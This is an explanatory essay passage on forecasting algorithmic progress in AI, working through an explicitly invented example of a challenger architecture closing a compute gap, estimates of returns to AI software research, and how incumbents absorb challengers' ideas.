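Scale is the hardest problem in comparing approaches, because the rate of improvement can depend on the compute budget. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 3,360 times at the budgets of large 2023 models, but perhaps only 20 times at 10^16 FLOP. Over those 11 years, the gain averaged 2.1 times a year for a large developer and 1.3 times a year for someone with a tiny budget.

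The rate also depends on which model is used for comparison. Suppose developers train the same modern transformer every year with a growing budget. Its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, because transformers benefit more from scale, but its advantage over an older transformer stays at a factor of two, which would count as no progress. The published rates are therefore not a safe substitute for retraining the incumbent under the challenger's test conditions.

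### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has followed these steps for four years and has the following record. All the numbers are made up.

| Year | Compute multiple | Fall in its natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 353 | |
| 1 | 143 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 106 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 48 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.4 |

The challenger now needs 32 times the incumbent's computation. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 3.47 and has fallen by an average of 0.6 a year, so at this pace the two will need equal computation in about 6 years.

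Four changes give only a rough estimate of the average. Their standard deviation is 0.29, so the standard error is 0.147, and with four observations a 95 percent interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.13 to 1.07, and parity could take from 3 to 26 years. Allowing for future shocks, as Farmer and Lafond's error formula does, widens that range to between 2.6 and 33 years. Measuring twice a year would narrow the range without future shocks to between 4 and 14 years, if the eight half-yearly changes were independent and implied the same amount of variation.

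If person-years spent on the challenger doubled every year, their growth rate g is 0.69, and k = r·g gives returns r of 0.6/0.69, or about 0.87. If growth later falls to 20 percent a year, the gap will close at only 0.16 a year, and parity will be about 22 years away instead of 6.

The forecast depends on which input is used to calculate r. If cumulative computation had grown fivefold each year, r would be 0.37, and a fall to 20 percent annual growth in computation would put parity 51 years away. If cumulative papers had grown by 50 percent a year, r would be 1.48, and a fall to 20 percent annual growth in papers would put parity 13 years away. As with lithium-ion cells, we can't tell from the record which input was responsible for the improvement.

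The 22-year figure also assumes that the challenger gets the incumbent's general improvements without extra research. If the incumbent becomes three times as efficient each year, a challenger that closes the gap at 0.6 a year is becoming 5.5 times as efficient. Much of that may come from data and training methods that both approaches share. But if the challenger's own researchers had to find all of it, their returns would be 2.45 rather than 0.87. Once their research slowed to 20 percent growth, the challenger would become only 1.6 times as efficient each year while the incumbent continued at 3, and the gap would nearly double every year.

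At the average rate, the multiple should fall to about 10 in the next two years. The researcher could decide now to stop backing the challenger if the multiple is still above 20 at that point. If yearly changes stay as variable as they have been, a challenger that is closing the gap at 0.6 a year would fail this test about 4 percent of the time, and one that had stopped closing it would pass about 13 percent of the time. A lower threshold would catch more stalled challengers but also reject more ones that are still closing the gap.

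### Returns to AI software research

The same quantity, r, is central to a debate about what happens if AI systems take over AI research. Doubling the efficiency of AI software would let the same computers run twice as many automated researchers. If r is above 1, their extra work makes each doubling take less time than the last, and progress speeds up without new computers. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

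Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists several, including 0.83 for computer chess from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, and 1.2 for computer vision from Davidson and Houlden. Ho and Whitfill estimated 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, uses a value of about 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues' work as typical of several fields, so readers can draw values on opposite sides of the threshold from the same research.

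Tadepalli's own estimate of r is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year) by the growth rate of research staff at leading laboratories (0.86). The efficiency rate comes mainly from the cost of running models, because that determines how many automated researchers a given set of computers can support. Tadepalli also argues that r must be above 1 and that AI systems must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency mattered more than all the other inputs combined.

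The disagreement over yearly gains therefore leads to disagreement over r. With the same growth in staff, a gain of 1.6 times a year would give an r of 0.55, 3 times would give 1.3, 10 times would give 2.7 and 60 times would give 4.8. These figures cover different periods and kinds of efficiency, but they show that the choice of study can decide the answer.

Epoch AI's review raises a more basic objection. If many gains appear only because developers train larger models, crediting them all to research staff makes the estimate of r too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise notes that current estimates assume that gains don't depend on scale, and calls for measurements at several scales.

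All of these estimates also come from methods that researchers chose to develop. A challenger that receives 1 percent of the field's effort hardly affects the estimates, even if it improves quickly with research. If automated researchers could switch to it, its returns to research would matter more than the incumbent's. A forecaster in 2016 who studied only improvements to LSTMs would have missed the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to that one change.

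This is a good reason to widen the error bars, but a weaker reason to raise the central estimate. A record from 2012 to 2023 already includes the transformer's success, so adding a bonus for future challengers could count the same kind of event twice. High early returns may also fade, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. And if you measure many young approaches and pick the one with the highest r, that estimate is probably partly luck.

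### When the incumbent absorbs the challenger's ideas

A challenger with better returns may still never overtake the incumbent, because the incumbent's developers can copy what works. Transformers have changed a great deal since 2017, though people still call them transformers. Developers have changed how the models encode word order and replaced their activation functions and normalisation. Many developers now also use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network handles each token.

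Suppose a challenger's researchers find improvements worth 1.0 a year on the logarithmic scale, and 40 percent of that gain also works in the incumbent. If nothing else changes, the gap closes at 0.6 a year, as in the invented example. If the incumbent's developers learn to use 80 percent of the gain, the gap closes at 0.2 a year, and a challenger that is 32 times behind needs 17 years to catch up. If they can use all of it, the gap never closes, even though the research is just as productive.

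The history of language models suggests that an established approach can absorb only some of a newer one's advantages. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the improvements transformers absorbed without changing how they respond to scale had raised training efficiency by a factor of about 2.6 by 2023, while replacing the LSTM with the transformer raised it by a factor of 352. Components are easy to borrow, but gaining an advantage that comes from the whole design may require switching to it. The paper extrapolates the larger figure from small experiments, so the exact ratio is very uncertain.

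A researcher can test for absorption directly by adding each of the challenger's new components to the incumbent and measuring the gain at the usual budgets. If most of the benefit transfers, the fall in the challenger's compute multiple probably won't last, because the incumbent's developers have good reason to run the same test.

Absorption also affects the estimates of returns to AI research. Ideas from outside the large laboratories improve the laboratories' models, but the staff counts leave out the people who had those ideas. If outside research has grown more slowly than laboratory staff, which seems likely given that OpenAI's staff more than doubled each year, then the growth rate in the denominator is too high, which makes the estimate of r too low. An investor in the challenger can lose everything through absorption, but a developer willing to use either approach still benefits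 from the research.
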